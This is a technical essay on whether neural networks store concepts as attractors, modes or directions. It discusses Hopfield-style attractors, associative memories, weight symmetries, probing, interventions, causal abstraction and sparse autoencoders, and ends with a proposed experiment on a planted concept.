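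Fumero and colleagues treat a strong resemblance between attractors and training examples as memorisation, but their measure can't distinguish a stored example from a prototype. A typical handwritten 1 will look very much like at least one of tens of thousands of training digits, even if the network has retained none of them individually. It would help to compare the attractors with as many unseen images as there are training images. If the attractors were just as close to the unseen images, "prototype" would be the better word.

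They also followed one network through its training on handwritten digits. At first every starting code led to the same attractor. The number of attractors then grew, and levelled off at about the same time as the error on new digits did. The attractors reached from random noise also became more similar to those reached from training images.

Their theory would explain why, because in it the loop moves codes towards regions where data is more common, and each attractor is a peak of the distribution of codes (a statistical mode). If the peaks were categories such as "1" and "7", this would connect attractors to concepts quite directly. But the proof assumes that the map shrinks all distances within a convex region containing every fixed point, and such a map can have only one fixed point. So the theorem can't cover a network with several attractors, which is the case that matters here.

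### Starting from noise

If attractors summarise what a network has learned, we should be able to recover some of it without any data. Fumero and colleagues tested this on the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a large collection of web images. They ran the loop on each of 4,096 random codes until the code stopped changing.

They then used the resulting attractors as building blocks for images. They took 500 test images from each of six datasets, which included satellite images and medical slides. For each image, an algorithm chose a few attractors and combined their codes to approximate the image's code. With the same number of building blocks, attractors gave a lower error than random perpendicular directions on all six datasets.

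The weights alone therefore contain usable information about images, and the loop recovers some of it. But random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because they contain no information about images. The attractors might do better only because they capture general properties of pictures, such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to be similar. Their success on satellite images and medical slides fits this explanation. Fumero and colleagues also didn't show that individual attractors correspond to anything a person could name.

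In another experiment, they used the path to an attractor to detect unfamiliar images. They took an image model trained on ImageNet and measured how far each new image's path stayed from the attractors of 2,000 training images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, this method wrongly accepted 26% to 30% of unfamiliar ones, depending on the dataset. A method based on distances to the training images themselves wrongly accepted 35% to 100%. However, that method averaged over 2,000 neighbours. If it used the same 2,000 images, it averaged over all of them instead of only the nearest, which would make it a weak baseline.

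### Facts without attractors

A Hopfield network maps a damaged pattern to the same pattern without the damage. Much of what we call knowledge maps one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, an example that *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) uses. Suppose each country $x$ has a vector $e_x$ and each capital $y$ has a vector $u_y$. If $f^*(x)$ is the capital of $x$, we can store all the facts in one matrix:

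$$W = \sum_x u_{f^*(x)}\, e_x^\top .$$

To look up a capital, we multiply the country's vector by $W$ and choose the capital whose vector has the largest inner product with the result. If the vectors for France, Japan, Paris and Tokyo are perpendicular and have length 1, then $W e_{\text{France}} = u_{\text{Paris}}$.

This matrix is a sum of outer products, like the weights of a Hopfield network. But feeding the answer back in gives $W u_{\text{Paris}} = 0$, because Paris isn't one of the stored inputs. The loop goes from France to Paris to zero and stays there. Its only attractor is the zero vector, so neither fact is an attractor, even though one pass retrieves both perfectly. The attractors in a Hopfield network come from pairing each pattern with itself, taking signs and running the result in a loop, not from the outer products alone.

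Cabannes, Şimşek and Bietti (2024), in *Learning Associative Memories with Gradient Descent*, analysed how training with cross-entropy loss builds such a matrix. The margin $m$ of a fact is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. With two possible answers, perpendicular input vectors and weights that start at zero, gradient flow gives

$$\dot m = \frac{c}{1+e^m}, \qquad m + e^m = 1 + ct ,$$

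where $c$ is proportional to how often the fact appears in the data. Suppose $c$ is 1 for a common fact and 0.1 for a rare one. At $t = 1$ their margins are 0.44 and 0.05, and at $t = 1{,}000$ they are 6.9 and 4.6. The rare fact gradually catches up, but neither margin ever stops growing. So this network gives the right answers although its facts aren't attractors of its activity and its weights never reach a fixed point. As in linear classifiers on separable data, only the direction of the weights settles.

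Facts can also interfere with each other. If two countries have similar vectors, learning one capital changes the network's answer for the other. Cabannes and colleagues studied a case where the two inputs have a cosine of 0.95 and one fact appears three times as often as the other. With perpendicular output vectors of length 1 and a step size of 10, their equations give margins of 5.1 for the common fact and −4.6 for the rare one after the first step, so the network gets the rare fact wrong. Both margins are positive after the second step, but the rare fact is wrong again after the third. The swings eventually shrink, and the network learns both facts. But Cabannes and colleagues show that when there are more facts than dimensions, this interference can erase most of the memories.

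*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that a memory using random vectors can hold about as many facts as it has weights, up to logarithmic factors. A matrix for 1,000-dimensional vectors has a million weights, so it can hold far more than 1,000 facts, much as superposition fits many features into few dimensions. Overlap between the vectors adds errors to the scores, but the lookup still works as long as the right answer scores highest.

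Research on language models increasingly uses this picture. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) interprets a transformer's weight matrices as associative memories of this kind, but notes that their inputs are often sums of several vectors rather than the vector of one word. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) treats the feed-forward layers and parts of the attention layers as where a language model stores facts, and neither paper's account requires the stored patterns to be attractors.

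### Examples, prototypes or concepts?

The attractors in the 500-photograph network are individual training photographs, and a photograph of one dog isn't the concept "dog". A basin of attraction, the set of inputs that lead to the same attractor, seems a better candidate for a concept because it groups many different inputs. Essex and colleagues describe basins as representing categories. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that their network recovered corrupted photographs about as well as a rule that picks the closest training photograph. If the network's basins follow that rule, a brown dog on grass and a brown horse on grass could fall in the same basin.

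If a network had one attractor for each kind of animal, with a basin containing most pictures of that animal, each attractor would be a prototype that a person could name. In a Hopfield network, these attractors would also determine the output, because the output is the state the network settles into. They would therefore count as concepts under the definition used here. None of the experiments with trained autoencoders has shown attractors of this kind.

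In most autoencoders, the attractors don't affect the output. Stable Diffusion, for example, decodes a finished code once, so it never runs the loop that Fumero and colleagues ran. The attractors describe how the encoder and decoder would behave if applied repeatedly, which may tell us something about the weights.

An ordinary image classifier can't run this loop, because its input is a photograph and its output is a list of scores. After neural collapse, it does give all the training photographs of dogs nearly the same activations in the last layer, much as a basin brings different starting points to the same place. But it computes those activations in one pass through a series of different layers, so nothing would restore them if we disturbed them.

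Fumero and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't apply directly to classifiers. They suggest training a decoder for such a model, or training a separate autoencoder on its activations, as researchers do with sparse autoencoders. Any attractors would then belong to a loop that includes the added network, and the original model doesn't run that loop in normal use.

Language models do have a loop when they write, because each word piece they produce becomes part of the next input. Fumero and colleagues report preliminary evidence that their approach extends to these models. However, the text gets longer with every pass, so the model never returns to exactly the same input, and the choice of each word piece is often partly random. A model stuck repeating a sentence may be in something like a stable cycle, but we wouldn't call that writing fault a concept. The model needs only one pass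 to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", so the fact can't be stored as an attractor of the writing loop.

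## What would show that a mode is the stored concept?

A mode is the stored concept if the network depends on that mode when using the concept and no rival description of the network fits equally well. We would want to know six things about any candidate, whether it is a singular mode, a trajectory mode, a direction in activation space or an attractor.

1. Does it persist under further training and noise?
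2. Does it keep its effects when we change the weights without changing the function?
3. Does it predict what the network does with new inputs that involve the concept?
4. Does removing or altering it change that behaviour and little else, compared with matched controls?
5. Does it recur in other training runs, or can we explain why it varies?
6. Can we exclude rival descriptions that fit equally well?

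Showing that a mode is the stored concept requires invariance, prediction, intervention and the exclusion of rivals. It requires persistence only if we also claim that the mode is stable, because a network with frozen weights could store a concept in a part that further training would destroy. Recurrence adds support but is not required.

### Concepts that move

The weak form of the persistence test requires only that the candidate last as long as the concept does. The strong form also requires training to restore the candidate after a perturbation, which would make it an attractor.

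Even the weak form is easy to test incorrectly, because a network can keep a concept while the direction that represents it changes. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) let the weights of two-layer linear networks wander at random among settings that all fit the data perfectly. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden values at the start soon stopped working, although the networks solved the task as well as before. Researchers should therefore search for the candidate again at each checkpoint, instead of checking whether the original direction still works.

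### Same function, different weights

These networks can wander because many weight settings compute the same function. In a two-layer linear network, the hidden values are $h = W_1x$ and the output is $W_2h$. If we choose any invertible matrix $G$, replace $W_1$ by $GW_1$ and replace $W_2$ by $W_2G^{-1}$, the output is

$$W_2G^{-1}\,GW_1x = W_2W_1x .$$

The function stays exactly the same, but every hidden vector changes from $h$ to $Gh$.

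For example, suppose a network has one input for "animal" and one for "flies", with an output for each. It multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 1. Here are two networks that do this, related by a $G$ with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1):

$$W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad GW_1 = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2G^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

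In the first network, "animal" produces the hidden vector (2, 0) and "flies" produces (0, 1), so the two vectors are at right angles. In the second, "animal" still produces (2, 0), but "flies" produces (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45 degrees.

| Quantity | Any invertible $G$ | $G$ is a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, loss and singular modes of $W_2W_1$ | Same | Same |
| What a linear probe can decode, if we refit the probe | Same | Same |
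| Local learning coefficient | Same | Same |
| Lengths of hidden vectors and angles between them | Usually change | Same |
| Sharpness and total squared weight | Usually change | Same |
| Hidden directions and the responses of single neurons | Usually change | Usually change |

This affects experiments, because a common way to remove a concept is to delete everything in the hidden vector that lies along the concept's direction. In the first network, deleting everything along (1, 0) removes "animal" without affecting "flies". In the second network, it also changes the hidden vector for "flies" from (1, 1) to (0, 1), so the output for something that flies but isn't an animal changes from (0, 1) to (−2, 1). We would conclude that "animal" is separate from "flies" in the first network but not in the second, though both compute the same function.

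We can avoid this by defining the candidate as a pair of directions. In the second network, the first layer writes "animal" along $d = (1, 0)$, and the second layer reads it along $r = (1, -1)$, the direction of the first row of its weights. Subtracting $(r\cdot h)\,d$ from the hidden vector removes "animal" and leaves "flies" unchanged, because $r\cdot(1,1) = 0$. Under any further $G$, $d$ becomes $Gd$ and $r$ becomes $(G^{-1})^\top r$, so neither $r\cdot h$ nor the effect of the removal changes. A matched pair of writing and reading directions can therefore pass the invariance test that a single hidden direction fails.

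Training can also narrow the choice of $G$. The squared weights add up to 10 in the first network and 15 in the second, so weight decay favours the first. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the smallest total differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer, so the data determines the angles between hidden vectors. Noise in the weights has a similar effect. If the two inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, small independent noise in every weight raises the loss 1.5 times as much in the second network as in the first. Good performance on new data doesn't narrow the choice, and neither does robustness to noisy inputs.

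Nonlinear networks have fewer exact symmetries, but their hidden values can still vary a great deal. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden values for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label for any training image.

### Why decoding a concept isn't enough

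Suppose we add a neuron to a trained ReLU network, with incoming weights that detect dogs and outgoing weights set to zero. A probe could now decode "dog" from the hidden layer, but the network's outputs would not change because the network never uses the neuron's information about dogs.

Ordinary training can also leave unused information in a network. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Yet a probe recovered the tense of other sentences from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

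Much of this information came from the networks' initial pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison on ordinary data, starting from random word vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. The automatic method for finding past-tense sentences agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time, so it probably let in some sentences in other tenses. But a small number of these seems unlikely to explain two nearly identical scores.

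The prediction test requires more than decoding, because the candidate has to predict the network's behaviour and not just the right label. Mistakes are especially useful because, when a network classifies every picture correctly, we can't distinguish a candidate that tracks dogs from one that tracks whether the network treats something as a dog. If the network mistakes a wolf for a dog, only the second candidate will predict the error. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use a similar condition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They say that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property.

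The test inputs also have to be new, because a concept of dogs should apply to a dog the network has never seen. A candidate that works only on the training examples could be a list of memorised cases.

### Removing it and replacing it

A candidate that predicts errors might still be a by-product of whatever causes them, so we also have to intervene on it. One method, amnesic probing, deletes the direction that a probe uses and measures how the output changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that such deletions can leave some of the information behind or damage other concepts, as deleting "animal" damaged "flies" above. They also point out that a network may have a second copy of the information, so its behaviour could stay the same even if it normally uses the deleted one.

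A redundant copy in the network may mask the effect of removing the candidate, so it helps to replace the candidate as well. We can run the network on a picture of a cat, set the candidate to the value it takes on a picture of a dog, and see whether the network now treats the cat as a dog. This may reveal an effect that removal missed, though the new value could also conflict with the redundant copy.

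Barez and colleagues measure whether an intervention changes "little else" by dividing its effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and on several control behaviours. If removing a candidate lowers accuracy on dogs by 40 points and on each of four other animals by 5 points, its specificity is 40/60, or 0.67. A part that mattered equally for all five animals would score 0.2. Honarvar's blocking experiment on the induction task couldn't provide such a score because the network had only one task.

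The effects of removing the candidate also need to be compared with the effects of removing other parts of the network. These parts should be similar to the candidate in size and in how often they are active, since removing a large or frequently active part tends to cause damage whatever its function. A part that serves another concept is a better control than a random direction.

### When only one run has the concept

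A candidate that recurs in many training runs is less likely to be an accident of one run or one analysis. But a network may still store a concept that appears in no other run. For example, a network that does modular addition using a wave of frequency 14 depends on that wave, even if every other network uses different frequencies. The symmetry of modular addition explains why the frequencies vary between runs, so this variation doesn't count against the candidate.

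Comparisons between runs can also mislead. In simulations of linear networks, Braun and colleagues measured how well one network's hidden values predicted another's. The accuracy depended less on whether the two networks computed the same function than on whether their hidden layers carried information irrelevant to the task. So two networks can have similar hidden values but compute different functions, or compute the same function with quite different hidden values.

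### One network, many explanations

More than one candidate can pass all these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the competing candidates in networks small enough to search almost completely. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

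The researchers first looked for subnetworks that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85, each of which could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then started from two recipes for computing XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the steps. A match counted only if swapping the neurons' values between inputs changed the output exactly as the recipe predicted. Both recipes matched, in a total of 159 ways. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one.

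XOR has only four distinct inputs, so it provides few chances to catch a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But the number rose steeply with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted subnetworks went from 38 to 910,000. Language models are much larger and do far more, so we can't tell from these experiments how many competing explanations there are for a typical explanation of a language model.

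Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem in language models. Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which is used to rebuild the activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed.

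They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. By this measure, two of the autoencoders shared only 42% of their features. About 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features still had a clear meaning, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

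The language model was the same each time, so the disagreement comes from the autoencoders, which can divide the same activations in several ways. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data whose true features they knew. When a feature occupied a subspace instead of a single direction, autoencoders could recover the subspace but split it differently with each seed. For such features, the subspace is a better candidate for the stored concept than any one autoencoder's direction.

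### Can causal abstraction choose between them?

One response is to demand a closer match between the explanation and the network. In causal abstraction, an explanation is a small algorithm whose variables each correspond to some part of the network. The algorithm and the network must respond in the same way to interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this as a common framework for many methods, including sparse autoencoders, activation patching and steering.

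Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the idea with a task about two pairs of objects, where the objects in each pair are either the same or different. The network has to decide whether the two pairs have the same relation. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. For two circles followed by a star and a moon, the results are "same" and "different", so the answer is no. If we replace the first result with "different", taken from another input, the answer becomes yes. If a network implements this algorithm, replacing the corresponding part of its activations with that part from the other input should also change its answer to yes. Earlier work had found such a match between the algorithm and a trained network, but only after rotating the hidden layer, because no group of individual neurons corresponded to either comparison.

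Méloux and colleagues' 159 matches had already passed a test of this kind. They argue that a fuller version of causal abstraction could exclude more of the competing explanations, because it also requires an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

But if we allow rotations, we also have to decide what else to allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Roughly, if every input produces a different hidden state, the map can recover the input from the hidden state and compute the algorithm's output itself. They tested this on language models with random, untrained weights, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should be completed with "Mary".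 With a sufficiently flexible map, the match was perfect, even though the models couldn't do the task.

This is a serious problem for causal abstraction with unrestricted maps, but less so in practice, because researchers can decide in advance to allow only linear maps, fit them on some inputs and test them on others, and check that the same procedure fails on an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity of the map does tell us something about the network. However, some concepts may not have a linear form. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest choosing the permitted maps according to what helps us predict and generalise, which is sensible but leaves room for disagreement.

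### Is a useful description enough?

Another response is that we don't need a unique explanation. Paulo and Belrose regard an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar position, that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that make the same predictions in different terms.

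This view is right for many purposes. Someone who wants to stop a model from giving dangerous advice needs an intervention that works on new inputs and has few side effects. It doesn't matter whether another decomposition would have worked equally well. But anyone who takes this view should stop calling the mode *the* stored concept, since the same could be said of any other decomposition that predicts equally well.

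The comparison with mechanics also helps limit the exclusion test. If two descriptions make the same predictions about every possible intervention on the network, no experiment can separate them, and we may as well treat them as one. We only need to exclude rival descriptions that predict a different result for some intervention we haven't tried yet.

### Does the concept belong to the function?

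A more radical view is that looking for a stored object is a mistake. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that an internal state gets its meaning from its causes and effects within a larger system. According to some versions of conceptual role semantics, this role is all there is to its meaning. The concept "dog" would then consist of what the network does with inputs about dogs, and no particular set of weights would contain it.

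The invariance test gives this view some support. In the linear network, the function survives every choice of $G$ while the hidden directions don't.

However, a network's function doesn't fully determine how it stores what it knows. The two networks with "animal" and "flies" compute the same function, but noise in the weights harms one more than the other. A giant table that listed the right answer for every possible picture could compute the same function as an image classifier without any internal part that detects dogs in general. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer a middle position, in which a part of the network can represent something because of its causal role, though we may need to change coordinates to find that part.

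The intervention test can help decide between these views, and the answer may vary from concept to concept. If we can change how a network treats dogs by altering one small part, without affecting much else, we can reasonably say that this part stores the concept. If every change that affects how it treats dogs also affects many other things, the concept may exist only in the function the network computes.

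### Testing one planted concept

We could apply all six tests to a small transformer that learns a concept we planted in its data. The data would contain 400 invented nouns, each randomly chosen to be a "dax" or not, and a "wug" or not. The network would answer eight yes-or-no questions about each noun. Four of the answers would depend only on whether it is a dax (such as whether it glows), and four only on whether it is a wug. The dax questions should come up somewhat more often, because modes of equal strength can mix. As a decoy, each noun would also have one of two prefixes, chosen at random, that never affect any answer. A probe should be able to decode the prefix even though the network doesn't need it to answer the questions.

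For 100 of the nouns, the training data would leave out two of the four dax questions. A network that had only memorised answers would have to guess the missing ones, but one with the concept could infer them from the other two. A few nouns should have conflicting answers in the training data, so that the network makes some mistakes for the candidate to predict. The researchers would choose the method for finding the candidate, and the scores it needs to pass, before looking at any results.

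To test persistence, researchers would continue training at a constant step size and search for the candidate again at intervals. They would then halve its strength and resume training twice from that point, once with all the questions and once without the dax questions. If the candidate recovers only when the dax questions are present, those questions cause the recovery. They should measure the candidate's own effect, since the network might regain its accuracy by relearning the answers elsewhere.

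The invariance test can use exact symmetries. In a standard attention head, there is nothing nonlinear between the value matrix and the output matrix, so we can insert any invertible $G$ and its inverse between them, as in the linear network. The same method should then find a part whose removal affects the same answers by the same amounts.

The intervention would take a noun that is a dax and replace the candidate's value with its value for a noun that isn't. The controls would be the corresponding part for "wug", the decoy's direction and random parts of the same size. The results should also distinguish between the main rival explanations.

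| What the candidate really is | Dax answers that flip | Wug answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| The concept "dax" | All four, including ones left out of training | None |
| A memorised answer to one question | One | None |
| A mixture of "dax" and "wug" | Some or all | Some |
| The decoy, or a by-product of the concept | None | None |

Finally, they would repeat the experiment with 20 random seeds. Some networks might lack the candidate because they store four separate answers instead of one concept, and these should do badly on the questions left out of training. The method should also find nothing in an untrained network or in one trained on shuffled answers. If a network answers the left-out questions correctly but no method finds a part that passes, it has the concept but no separate part that we can identify as its store, as the functional view would predict.
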